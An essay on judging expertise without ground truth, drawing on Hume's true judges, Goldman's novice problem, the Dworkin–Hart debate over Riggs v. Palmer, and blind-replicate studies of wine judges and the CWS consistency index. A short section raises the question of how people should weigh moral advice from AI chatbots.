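# Recognizing Expertise Without Ground Truth: Law, Art, Wine, Editing and AI Moral Judgment

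## What it means to assess a judge without ground truth

People usually measure expertise by results. When a weather forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check her record by seeing whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days she said that. Nobody can score a wine judge or an appeal judge this way. If a taster gives a Burgundy 93 points, no later event will show that it deserved 88. If an appeal court rules that a contract is void, the losing side may complain and law professors may criticise the ruling, but no independent measurement can settle whether it was correct.

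Yet people rank judges in such fields all the time. Wine competitions invite some tasters back and drop others, lawyers have firm opinions about which judges are good, and a museum may pay a great deal for one art historian's opinion and ignore another's. To rank judges, assessors give a judge the same case twice, hide the maker's name, count how often colleagues agree with the judge or cite her, note how often a higher court overturns her, or wait to see whose minority opinion later prevails. These methods all produce numbers, but it is harder to say how the numbers relate to being right, and we need a few definitions first.

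### Four terms and a small example

Ground truth is a correct answer that someone can establish without relying on the judges under assessment. Rain gauges provide it for weather forecasters. Consistency is how far one judge gives the same verdict on the same case each time, and agreement is how far different judges give the same verdict on the same case. Validity is how far verdicts track what they are supposed to track, which even repeatable verdicts may fail to do. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the judges' opinion, such as dating the wood of a panel painting.

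Suppose a master painted five pictures and a copyist painted five others. Each judge sees every picture twice, in shuffled order, without recognising it the second time. Anna always mistakes each painter's work for the other's, so she is perfectly consistent and all twenty of her verdicts are wrong. Ben is right 80% of the time and errs at random, so on average he gives the same verdict twice on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. A test of consistency therefore ranks Anna above Ben. If a third judge has the same training as Anna, that judge and Anna agree on every picture, and a test of agreement also ranks both above Ben. Someone who knew the truth about the pictures could correct Anna's verdicts by reversing them, but would not need her verdicts in the first place.

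Asking a judge the same yes-or-no questions twice can set an upper limit on his validity without any ground truth, but not a lower one. If he answers a question differently the second time, one of the two answers is wrong. A judge who contradicts himself on four of the ten pictures has given at least four wrong verdicts out of twenty, whoever painted them, so his validity cannot exceed 80 per cent.

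### Hidden truths, late truths and disputed truths

That arithmetic assumes that each picture has one right label. This is a safe assumption for pictures because somebody painted each one, even if the painter is dead and the documents are lost. The assessor just can't observe who it was. A juror is in much the same position towards a crime he did not witness. He can still find out whether a witness was at the scene, or how good her eyesight is, and in art a laboratory result occasionally settles a dispute between connoisseurs.

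In other fields, judgments can be checked, but only later. Further play and deeper analysis can test a chess master's judgment that White is winning, and a weather forecast can be checked after only a day. But people who need the advice need it before the answer is known.

With taste, hard legal cases and morals, people dispute whether there is a truth at all. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume set out the sceptical view that only one of a thousand opinions on a matter of fact is right, while a thousand different feelings about the same object are all right, because a feeling claims nothing about the object. He then gave the common-sense reply that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, equal to Milton. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, point out that we can rate most experts by how reliably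 they achieve the ends of their trade, but that in ethics people disagree about the ends themselves. Even when nobody knows who painted a picture, we know what it would mean to find out, but with a moral verdict that too is in doubt.

One field can raise all three kinds of question. In wine, the grape and vintage of an unlabelled glass are hidden facts, how the wine will taste in ten years can be known only later, and whether it is beautiful is open to dispute. A taster may be excellent at identifying the grape and vintage but have no special authority on whether the wine is beautiful.

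### The layman's choice between rival experts

How can someone who knows little about a subject tell which expert to believe? The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) gave it its modern form, in which a novice must decide which of two putative experts who contradict each other deserves more trust, without becoming an expert himself. Unlike a fellow expert, the novice can't grade them using his own views on the subject, because he has none or doesn't trust the ones he has.

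Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what the leading people in the field think of them, but may still be wrong on the main question. Where people dispute whether a field has any truths, everyone can accept only the weaker sense. Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to decide which expert to trust.

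- The arguments that the experts give. Many of their statements are "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot check them, so he can seldom follow an argument all the way to its conclusion. He can notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, and take this as a fallible sign of greater knowledge. Speed and polish are much poorer signs, because a coach can supply them.
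- Agreement from other experts. Numbers add weight only so far as these experts formed their views at least partly independently of one another.
- Appraisals by "meta-experts", people who rate the experts, including the degrees and licences that they award. Goldman treats this as agreement in another form, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves hold to be fundamental.
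- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies had sponsored. A bias that a whole profession shares is far harder for an outsider to see.
- Past track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source.

Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record because they can sometimes check a statement later that they could not judge when it was made. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day can find out by looking up. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have a way of knowing that the rest of us lack, especially when there are many possible answers. A doctor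 who picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands has probably not guessed. People with proven records can then train and vouch for others, which gives us reason to trust diplomas and expert opinion generally.

This last step causes trouble for wine, law and morals. If credentials and agreement are credible only because track records support them, they are not credible in a field without track records. Diplomas and promotions in such a field show only that earlier tasters or judges approved.

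In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only an expert can find the experts in it, and he considers morality and aesthetics among the likeliest cases. In some other fields, outsiders can test expertise directly, by whether the car starts or the axe hits the target. In others they can test it through a neighbouring field. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors run. People on a cognitive island have to choose advisers using the judgment they want to improve. Someone with a fairly sound moral sense may choose well, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, even if he is diligent and honest. Nguyen still thinks expert advice can be useful on an island, because people who already have some competence can learn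 from others who have it.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, even about science. He accepts Goldman's five criteria but denies that novices can apply them well enough to settle a real dispute. In the dispute over climate change, both sides have smooth rebuttals and can name supporters. When the dissenters dismiss the majority as groupthink, only someone who knows the field can say how much its members ought to rely on one another. So the criteria help people extend trust from good sources to new ones, but do little for anyone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. Levy's examples come from debates with well-prepared dissenters, and his objection is much weaker for a mechanic, whose repairs anybody can watch, but it applies fully to a critic or a moral adviser.

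Bina and colleagues conclude that track record, qualifications, reputation and consensus are all poor markers of a reliable moral adviser, because each presupposes agreement on what such an adviser would get right. At different times people have treated priests, shamans, philosophers and the old as moral experts. Even so, in a 2022 survey of more than four thousand philosophers, reported in the same article, a large majority believed in moral expertise, though they disagreed about what it is.

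### Hume's true judges and the key in the cask

Hume faced the same difficulty with critics, and he dealt with it by describing the good judge instead of the right verdict. In his account, a true judge has five marks. He has enough delicacy to notice small ingredients in a mixture. He has practice in the art, and has compared many works of different merit. He is free from prejudice, so friendship or enmity with the author does not sway him. He also has the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such people, wherever they are found.

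Hume explains delicacy by retelling a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste a cask of old wine from a good vintage. The first calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the second calls it good apart from a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key found in the cask independently confirms that the two men could taste leather and iron. It does not prove that the wine was good, which nobody present had denied, or that a trace of iron makes a wine worse. Hume adds that if nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine, and those of the people who laughed at them just as dull, but this would have been harder to prove. So one person can be a better judge than another even in a field where nobody can show it.

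Hume himself asked where such critics are to be found and how we can tell them from pretenders. Later readers objected that his account is circular, because we need good taste to find the people who have it. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the circle, which has three steps: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and those with the five marks are the ones who approve good works.

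Windsor first asks which marks of a good critic are open to the charge. Assessors can look for good sense and freedom from prejudice in matters of fact, without settling what good art is. Practice and comparison require only that the critic has seen enough works, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder to assess because it means noticing the features that please or displease, and somebody has to say which features those are. Hume turns to works that have pleased people across centuries and countries, a test that doesn't depend on any panel of critics. General rules drawn from those works serve the same purpose as the key. If a critic accepts a rule in a plain example and then misses a case of it in the picture before him, he has to admit that the fault is his own. Windsor imagines two visitors in front of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one of whom points out that the disciple's far hand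 is too large. After a day of such observations, the other would be right to concede that his friend has the better eye.

The reply removes the circle but makes everything depend on long survival, which is itself an uncertain guide. Windsor admits that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century and stayed there until the early twentieth. The rules also vary with style, since a hand that is too large is a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but may not be one in a cubist painting. Kivy also saw a further problem, which recent commentators tend to find more serious than the circle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Somebody must decide that a critic's responses are delicate enough and his comparisons the right ones, and these are again judgments of value. Hume thought everyone would agree that the five marks make a better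 critic. Windsor doubts it, and mentions the art critic Clement Greenberg, who refused to study a painting at length before giving his verdict.

Philosophers of ethics have followed Hume's approach without always mentioning him. Bina and colleagues describe a list by Schaefer and Savulescu of six capacities that make a reliable moral judge: logical competence, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to changing one's mind, understanding of other people's situations, and avoidance of bias. The list is attractive because most of these capacities can be tested. But the tests cannot show that having the capacities leads to the right verdict, and Schaefer and Savulescu claim only that philosophical methods are "at least somewhat reliable".

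Hume did not expect even the best critics to agree on everything. He thought that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that differences due to age, temperament or country were blameless. Scholars still argue over whether his true judges converge. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) reads Hume as saying that their joint verdict sets the standard because it includes the blameless differences. If that is right, two judges can disagree without either being mistaken, and an assessor who counts every disagreement as an error will mark down good judges.

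### Moral advice from AI

The problem now extends to language models, AI systems trained on text, because people have begun to ask them personal and moral questions. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT in early 2026, and describes millions of people talking to chatbots that pose as spiritual guides, some of them to confess moral failings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people wanted advice on what to do next in roughly 6 per cent of a million conversations with the company's model Claude. Newsday reported that most of these concerned health and careers, so the strictly moral share must be smaller. But health and career questions often have a moral side, as when a daughter asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after her father. She is in the position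 of Goldman's novice, and must judge the reply mostly by its fluency.

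## Whether hard questions have right answers

To rank judges, an assessor must first decide what makes a verdict good. Suppose two appeal judges hear the same case and reach opposite results. If the case has one right answer, at least one of them has made a mistake, and it makes sense to ask which of them is right more often. If it has none, both may have done their work well. Legal philosophers have argued about this more thoroughly than critics or wine tasters have. Much of their argument concerns Ronald Dworkin's claim that even hard legal cases almost always have one right answer.

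### A murderer claims his inheritance

In 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York State, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of the rest to his grandson Elmer. Two years later he remarried and showed some intention of changing the will. Elmer, who was sixteen and lived with him, knew what the will contained and poisoned him to stop him from changing it. A court convicted Elmer of second-degree murder, and while he was serving his sentence the daughters sued to keep him from inheriting. The facts were clear, and the will met every formal requirement.

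Two lower courts ruled for Elmer. In 1889 the state's highest court reversed them, with two judges dissenting. The majority and dissenting opinions both appear in the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. Judge Earl, for the majority, conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. But he reasoned that the legislators had wanted to carry out the wishes of the dead and would have excluded an heir who killed for his legacy if anyone had asked them. He cited a Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. He also relied on an old common-law maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. The United States Supreme Court had recently applied the same principle to a man who murdered someone whose life he had insured.

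Judge Gray answered that the matter did not lie "within the domain of conscience". The legislature had specified how a person may revoke a will, and Palmer had not used any of those methods. Gray cited an 1820 Kentucky case in which an heir had snatched a will to stop its owner from destroying it, and the court still enforced the will. In his view, taking the farm from Elmer meant writing a new will for a dead man and adding to the punishment Elmer had already received. Most American courts at first rejected the majority's decision, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, although it is now settled law in New York.

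### Dworkin's right-answer thesis

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Dworkin used the case to argue that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule, such as the requirement that a will have two witnesses, either applies or does not, whereas a principle, such as that no one should profit from their own wrong, is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The law does let some people profit from wrongs. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to cross it. If principles are part of the law, a judge who weighs them is still applying the law, even when no rule settles the case.

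In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience. Hercules works out which set of principles best justifies the whole of his community's constitution, statutes and precedents, and decides each new case by those principles. Real judges can do only a small part of this, for the area of law before them. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), Dworkin turned the idea into a test of truth, by which a statement such as "this contract is valid" is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite.

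Dworkin uses two tests to decide which justification of the law is best. Fit is how much of the settled law someone who held the theory would have enacted, and political morality is how close the theory comes to the rights that people really have. *Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) shows how the tests work together by imagining novelists who each add a chapter to the same book. One of them receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and must decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or a good man whom a greedy society has corrupted. If the existing chapters allow both readings, she picks the one that makes the better novel; otherwise she must use the one that fits. A judge likewise continues the work of earlier judges, but when more than one reading fits, he picks the most just. Dworkin called this view "law as integrity" in *Law's Empire* (1986).

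We can apply both tests to Elmer's case. On one reading, the statutes are a complete code for wills and courts may not add exceptions, which fits the Kentucky case and the strict formalities of wills. On the other, the statutes are part of a body of law that denies wrongdoers their gains, which fits the insurance case and the rule that a will obtained by fraud is void. If both readings fit well enough, Hercules must ask which makes the law more just. Most people would expect him to rule against Elmer, but there are moral reasons on Gray's side too, since people need to be able to rely on written rules.

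Dworkin accepted that a legal question could have no right answer if two answers tied. He thought such ties were extremely rare in a mature legal system such as the American or British one, because it contains so much settled law for a theory to fit. Even if two theories fitted equally well, they would seldom be equally just. He did not claim that anybody could prove which answer was right.

### Open texture and discretion

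The main view opposing Dworkin's came from H. L. A. Hart, his predecessor as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford. Schauer (2008) traces Hart's most famous example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, to a 1958 article. Cars fall in the rule's "core", and unclear cases fall in its "penumbra". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) asked whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. He called this uncertainty about what a rule covers the law's "open texture".

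Open texture comes partly from vague words, but Hart thought the deeper cause was that legislators cannot foresee every case and so have not fully decided what they want. Until somebody brings a toy car to the park, nobody has settled whether quiet there matters more than children's pleasure. The judge then has to choose, and his choice makes the rule more definite for future cases. This explains *Riggs* better than vagueness does, because nobody found the words of the statutes unclear, and the legislators had not thought about murderers inheriting from their victims.

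Hart thought that a judge's discretion has limits. He gave the example of a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". A rate is plainly unfair if it is high enough to hold the public to ransom or too low to keep the business going. Between these extremes, an official has to find a reasonable compromise among conflicting interests. Hart denied that any one figure is uniquely correct, so a range of answers can be acceptable.

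Dworkin replied that vague words need not make the law uncertain. He imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts void, and a contract that Tom and Tim sign on a Sunday. Even if "sacrilegious" is vague, the law also includes rules for interpreting statutes. Courts might hold that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases it indisputably covers, which would make the contract valid. Hart had already objected that rules of interpretation contain general words too, so they reduce uncertainty without removing it. Dworkin treated those further vague words as more facts for the judge to take into account. His argument shows that a vague word does not prove that a case has no right answer, but it does not show that the case has one. Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) describes his logical argument as only a preliminary step.

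Dworkin also appealed to the way judges talk. Even in the hardest cases they write as if they were finding the law, and lawyers address them the same way. Hart (1994), in the *Postscript* to the second edition of his book, called this ritual language. He noted that eminent judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Lord Reid had acknowledged, when speaking more reflectively, that judges sometimes make law. Hart agreed that judges look for principles in the existing law before they choose. But in a hard case there may be principles on both sides, and the judge has no settled ranking of them. A judge could avoid choosing only if the law always contained some higher principle that fixed their relative weights. This objection is much harder for Dworkin to answer than the one about vague words.

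### The legal realists and Mackie

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s went further than Hart. They held that, at least in the cases that reach appeal courts, the accepted legal materials often support either result, and that a judge's reaction to the facts does more to explain the decision. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, later collected the maxims that courts use to read statutes and arranged them in opposing pairs. For example, one maxim forbids a court to go beyond the text of a statute, which would support Gray's position, and its partner allows the court to do so to achieve the statute's purpose, which would support Earl's.

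This weakens Dworkin's argument that a mature legal system has few ties. More precedents can rule out more theories, but they can also give each side more to cite. Still, Llewellyn's pairs do not show that both maxims in a pair are equally good in a given case. The realists' claim is also weaker for law as a whole than for appeals, because people seldom pay to appeal a case with an obvious answer.

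The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected in *The Third Theory of Law* (1977) that moral judgments are partly subjective, so any theory that makes the law depend on them, as Dworkin's does, makes the law partly subjective too. Two judges could then follow Dworkin's method without error and reach different results because they started from different moral views.

Dworkin answered this kind of scepticism by distinguishing two forms of it. An external sceptic denies that there are any moral truths but usually goes on arguing about justice, and his philosophy gives him no reason to think Elmer's case was as good as his aunts'. An internal sceptic holds that neither side has the better case, and must give moral or legal reasons for that. Dworkin also rejected the assumption that a statement can be true only if one could prove it to every rational person, since nobody can prove the assumption itself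 that way. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, likewise defends objective truth in morals on the ground that people who argue about right and wrong assume they can be mistaken.

Dworkin illustrated the point with a game in which readers of *David Copperfield* debate facts about David that Dickens left out, such as whether he had an affair with his friend Steerforth. Nobody can prove the answer, but some answers make better sense of the story than others, and the players recognise good arguments on either side. But nothing in the novel helps settle whether David had type-A blood. Dworkin accepted that this question has no right answer, and that there could be legal questions like it.

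The game shows that an answer can be better than its rivals even if nobody can prove it, but it does not show how many legal questions resemble the one about David's blood. It also does not fully answer Mackie. An external sceptic may go on judging as before, but it matters to someone assessing judges whether there are moral truths for the judges to track or only convictions that they share.

### Values without a common scale

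Dworkin wrote in 1978 that a successful objection would have to show either that moral theory is itself indeterminate or that its values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. John Finnis, a natural lawyer at Oxford, made this argument in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990). Finnis believes in objective goods and some absolute moral duties, so he is not a sceptic. He also dismissed the argument from disagreement, because whether people disagree has no bearing on who is right. But he thought that looking for the one right answer to a hard case was like looking for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest".

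On his account, a case is hard when the two tests rank the answers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A scores 9 for fit and 5 for justice, while answer C scores 6 for fit and 9 for justice. If the two tests count equally, C wins by 7.5 to 7. If fit counts for 60 per cent, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2. The winner depends on the weights, and Finnis argued that neither law nor reason supplies them. The example also makes the comparison look easier than it is, because it puts fit and justice on one scale.

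Dworkin once proposed that judges choose the most just answer among those that fit the legal record well enough. Finnis objected that Dworkin never explained how much fit was enough. By 1982 Dworkin was treating this threshold as a rule of thumb. He wrote that fit and justice were rough names for parts of a single question, about what makes the legal record most attractive as political morality. On this view, consistency is itself a political value, so a judge can compare it with others. Finnis replied to the later version, in Dworkin's *Law's Empire*, that talk of a "balance" of political virtues is only a metaphor if nobody can say how to weigh them. He also argued that judges are sincere when they write as if they had found the only right answer, because once a person has chosen, the reasons for the choice seem to outweigh the rest.

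Dworkin could still say that people who find two answers equally good have not thought hard enough. Joseph Raz, another Oxford legal philosopher, suggested a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a woman regards a career in law and a career in music as equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should make her prefer law. If it does not, neither career is better than the other, but they are not equal either. In an Oxford thesis, Grant (2014) applies a similar idea to judges. He argues that incommensurable values create a "range of reasonableness" in which a judge may reasonably decide either way, and that even a large improvement to one option may leave both inside it. Raz's test is not decisive, because someone who was merely unsure which career was better might also be unmoved by a small rise in pay.

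Some answers can be ruled out even when values are incommensurable. A judge can reject an answer that is worse on both tests, and Finnis thought that some acts, such as intentional killing, are always wrong. He contrasted decisions that reason guides only partly with decisions that it does not guide at all. Reason cannot determine whether a community should limit traffic to 10 miles an hour, but once the community has chosen a limit, its courts have a definite standard for judging drivers.

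Vague words and persistent disagreement therefore do little to weaken Dworkin's thesis. The lack of a ranking among principles weakens it more, because it removes much of the reason for believing that nearly all cases have a right answer, though it doesn't prove that any particular case lacks one. The two sides also came closer together. In an unused draft for the *Postscript*, Hart credited Raz with noticing that Dworkin's later theory in effect gave judges a power to make law much like the one Hart had described.

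### The same dispute about art

Realists about aesthetic value hold that a work can really be graceful or clumsy, and that some people see this better than others. The philosopher Frank Sibley compared such qualities to colours, which are real even though only people with the right eyesight can see them. Relativists deny that a work has value apart from the people who value it. In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith argued that value depends on the needs and circumstances of particular people, so two critics who disagree about a poem may both be right for readers like themselves. A relativist can still fault a critic for misreading a work's plot.

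Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, treated doubts about beauty and doubts about wickedness as parts of the same general scepticism. But he accepted that some questions about art have no answer, such as the critics' question of whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins. He thought that neither answer would make the play any better, so neither was best. Someone can agree with him and still believe that *Hamlet* is a great play, just as someone can be sure that a fine Burgundy is better than vinegar without believing that it must be better or worse than a fine claret.

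### What an assessor should look for

If there is one right answer, either Earl or Gray was wrong about Elmer, and an assessor should look for signs that a judge tends to reach right answers. These might include giving the same verdict when shown the same case again, agreeing with judges who worked independently, or turning out to be right when new evidence appears.

If there is a range of acceptable answers, the same signs can mislead. Suppose each case has three equally acceptable answers, and two excellent judges pick among them at random. They will agree on a third of the cases, though neither has made a mistake. An assessor who believes each case has a single right answer will conclude that at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy cannot exceed two thirds. Even a later overruling may only show that another court preferred a different acceptable answer.

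Consistency still matters within a range of acceptable answers, but the reason is fairness. Finnis points out that fairness requires each judge to treat people, as nearly as possible, as every other judge would. If two people commit the same offence in the same circumstances, and one is sentenced to two years in prison and the other to four, both sentences may be acceptable, but the second person has a reasonable complaint.

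If a hard question has no single right answer, an assessor can only exclude the verdicts outside the acceptable range and grade the reasoning behind the rest. A judge who gave Elmer the farm because he saw nothing wrong with poisoning a grandfather would fail. Earl and Gray would both pass, and the assessor could then compare how they dealt with the precedents against them. Earl explained why he would not follow a North Carolina case that had let a widow keep her share of her husband's estate although she had helped to murder him, but he did not address the Kentucky case about the stolen will. Most of the assessor's work will be comparing reasoning in this way, because plainly unacceptable answers seldom come up in practice, as Hart said of his extreme rates.

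## Testing whether verdicts repeat

People have reason to want a judge who would decide the same case the same way next week, even when a hard question has several right answers. The simplest way to test this is to give her the same case twice and keep her from recognising it the second time. This is easy with wine, since two glasses from one bottle look alike.

### Three glasses from one bottle

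The best-known trial of this kind took place at the California State Fair's wine competition, where Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, analysed the judges' performance from 2005 to 2008. Hodgson reported in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) that 65 to 70 judges took the test each year. They worked in panels of four, and each panel tasted a set of 30 wines with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them.

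About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent on wines they disliked than on wines they liked. Hodgson also found that differences between the wines alone could explain the awards of only about half of the panels. In the other panels, medals presumably depended partly on who the judges were.

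Grouping scores into medals makes judges look a little less consistent than they are. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets silver at 85 points and gold at 90, so a judge who gives the same wine 89, 90 and 91 has varied by only two points but awarded both silver and gold. Medal boundaries alone don't explain a jump from bronze to gold, which takes at least six points on the same scale.

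Jeffrey Bodington, who has analysed data from the same competition and others, compared judges' scores with what chance would produce. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), he examined four tastings with hidden repeats. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds came within two ranks, which is closer than chance alone would be likely to produce. In *Rate the Raters* (2021), he used correlations to rate 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' scores correlated strongly with one another, but the scores of about 10 per cent looked no different from random ones. Correlation measures agreement with other judges, so a consistent judge with unusual taste could also fail this test.

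Tasting conditions cause some of the inconsistency. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, lists things that can change between two pours of the same wine. Palates tire, a dry and acidic wine may seem refreshing after several sweet ones, and wine loses alcohol and other volatile substances as it stands in the glass. A judge who fails the test during a flight of 30 might pass it with five wines and a rest. But competitions award medals after flights like these, so Hodgson's version of the test is the right one for a shopper who wants to know how much to trust a medal.

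A longer Australian study was more favourable to the tasters. In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawel and Godden (2008) collected scores over 15 years from 571 people, three quarters of them winemakers, who took a course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. The tasters knew they were being assessed but not which wines they would taste twice. Two thirds of them reproduced their scores to a statistically significant degree with red wines, but only half did with whites, perhaps because they judged the quality of reds partly by depth of colour. Combining three tasters' scores made the results for reds more repeatable.

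Statistical significance is a low bar here, since it means only that chance is unlikely to explain the match. A taster who scored every wine two points higher the second time would also pass, because the order of her wines would not change. She might still award different medals, so both studies can be right.

A taster may pass the test with one wine and fail it with another. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* describes a tasting in which members of the American Association of Wine Economists received three hidden pours of a Sauvignon Blanc and three of a Pinotage, a South African red. They also tasted five other wines of each grape once. Those who scored the repeated Sauvignon Blanc reliably were mostly reliable on the other five Sauvignon Blancs, but the same link was very weak for Pinotage. So a competition that wants to certify its judges would have to test them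 with repeated pours of several kinds of wine.

Verdicts can also be compared across competitions that judge the same wine. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) covers more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 that entered more than three of the competitions, 47 per cent won a gold medal, but 84 per cent of those winners got no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine any likelier to win it at another. If every competition gave gold medals to a tenth of its entrants by lottery, a wine that entered six would have a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent chance of winning at least one. Competitions differ in their judges and in the other wines they taste, so this is a harsher test than having one judge taste the same wine twice, but the results suggest that one gold medal on a label gives a shopper very little information.

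In 2012, the accounting scholar Robert Ashton compared wine judges with experts in other fields, including medicine and auditing, and found the wine judges less consistent when repeating their judgments. But the usual measure of consistency, the correlation between first and second scores, depends on how different the cases are as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge's scores for any one wine vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the wines' typical scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. If the wines are more alike, with a standard deviation of 2, the same judge's correlation falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50. Wines in a competition probably differ less than patients in a clinic do, which may explain part of the gap.

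### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

A judge who gives every wine 85 points is perfectly repeatable, but the scores are useless because they don't distinguish one wine from another. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed a measure that also rewards a judge for telling cases apart. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS), named partly after the statistician William Cochran, divides discrimination (how much the judge's scores differ between cases) by inconsistency (how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again).

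Suppose that Carla and Dan each taste three wines twice.

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90, 90 | 85, 86 | 80, 79 | 55.5 | 0.33 | 167 |
| Dan | 90, 82 | 85, 88 | 80, 86 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 0.4 |

Inconsistency is the average variance of the three pairs of scores, where the variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference. Carla's pairs have variances of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.33. Dan's have variances of 32, 4.5 and 18, which average 18.2. Discrimination is the variance of the three pair averages, doubled because each average rests on two scores. Carla's averages are 90, 85.5 and 79.5, with a variance of 27.75, so her discrimination is 55.5. Dan's are 86, 86.5 and 83, so his is 7.2. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is the F-ratio from an analysis of variance.

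Someone who scored at random would tend to get an index around 1, so Dan has shown no sign that he can tell these wines apart. Carla clearly can, but the exact size of her index means little. If she had given the third wine 80 and 78 instead of 80 and 79, her index would have dropped from 167 to 73, and if she had repeated every score exactly, it would have been infinite. It is safer to use the index to compare judges who scored the same large set of cases than to treat it as a grade.

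To find out whether the index tracks skill, Weiss and Shanteau had to test it on tasks that have right answers. In *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, a report to the US Air Force's research office, Weiss (2007) concluded that it worked reasonably well for mental arithmetic and golf putting. In the putting experiment, twelve experienced golfers aimed at a target from several distances. The researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball rolled, ignoring how close it came to the target. Even so, the index's ranking of the golfers had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was about 0.5. These correlations are moderate, so the golfer with the highest index would not always be the best putter.

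The index's clearest success was in air traffic control. Weiss and Shanteau had teams and individuals direct simulated aircraft, and calculated the index from the time planes took to cross the controller's sector. People who know the job make too few errors to be ranked by error count, but the index still showed improvement with practice. When other researchers tried the index on working controllers in realistic simulators, those with high scores also made fewer mistakes, such as letting aircraft come too close together.

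The index did worse with pilots' judgments of bad weather. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of flying scenarios. Scores on the index were unrelated to flying experience and did not differ significantly between the three groups. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students, who presumably knew least about flying, were the most consistent.

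The researchers suspected that people were remembering their earlier answers. They ran the experiment again with qualified pilots and added a task meant to block memory, and this time the more experienced pilots scored higher. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than if they had predicted the result from the start. The second experiment also left out the geography students. Flying experience is an imperfect standard too, since a pilot can fly for twenty years without becoming good at judging storms.

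Memory limits the test far more in law than in wine. A judge who hears the same murder trial twice will remember the first one, and people who want to look consistent may repeat an answer they now think is wrong. Assessors can use short written cases, leave months between readings, or change names and other details, though they have to be sure the changes don't affect what the verdict should be. The problem is smaller for an AI system that keeps no memory between conversations, since researchers can ask it the same moral question hundreds of times.

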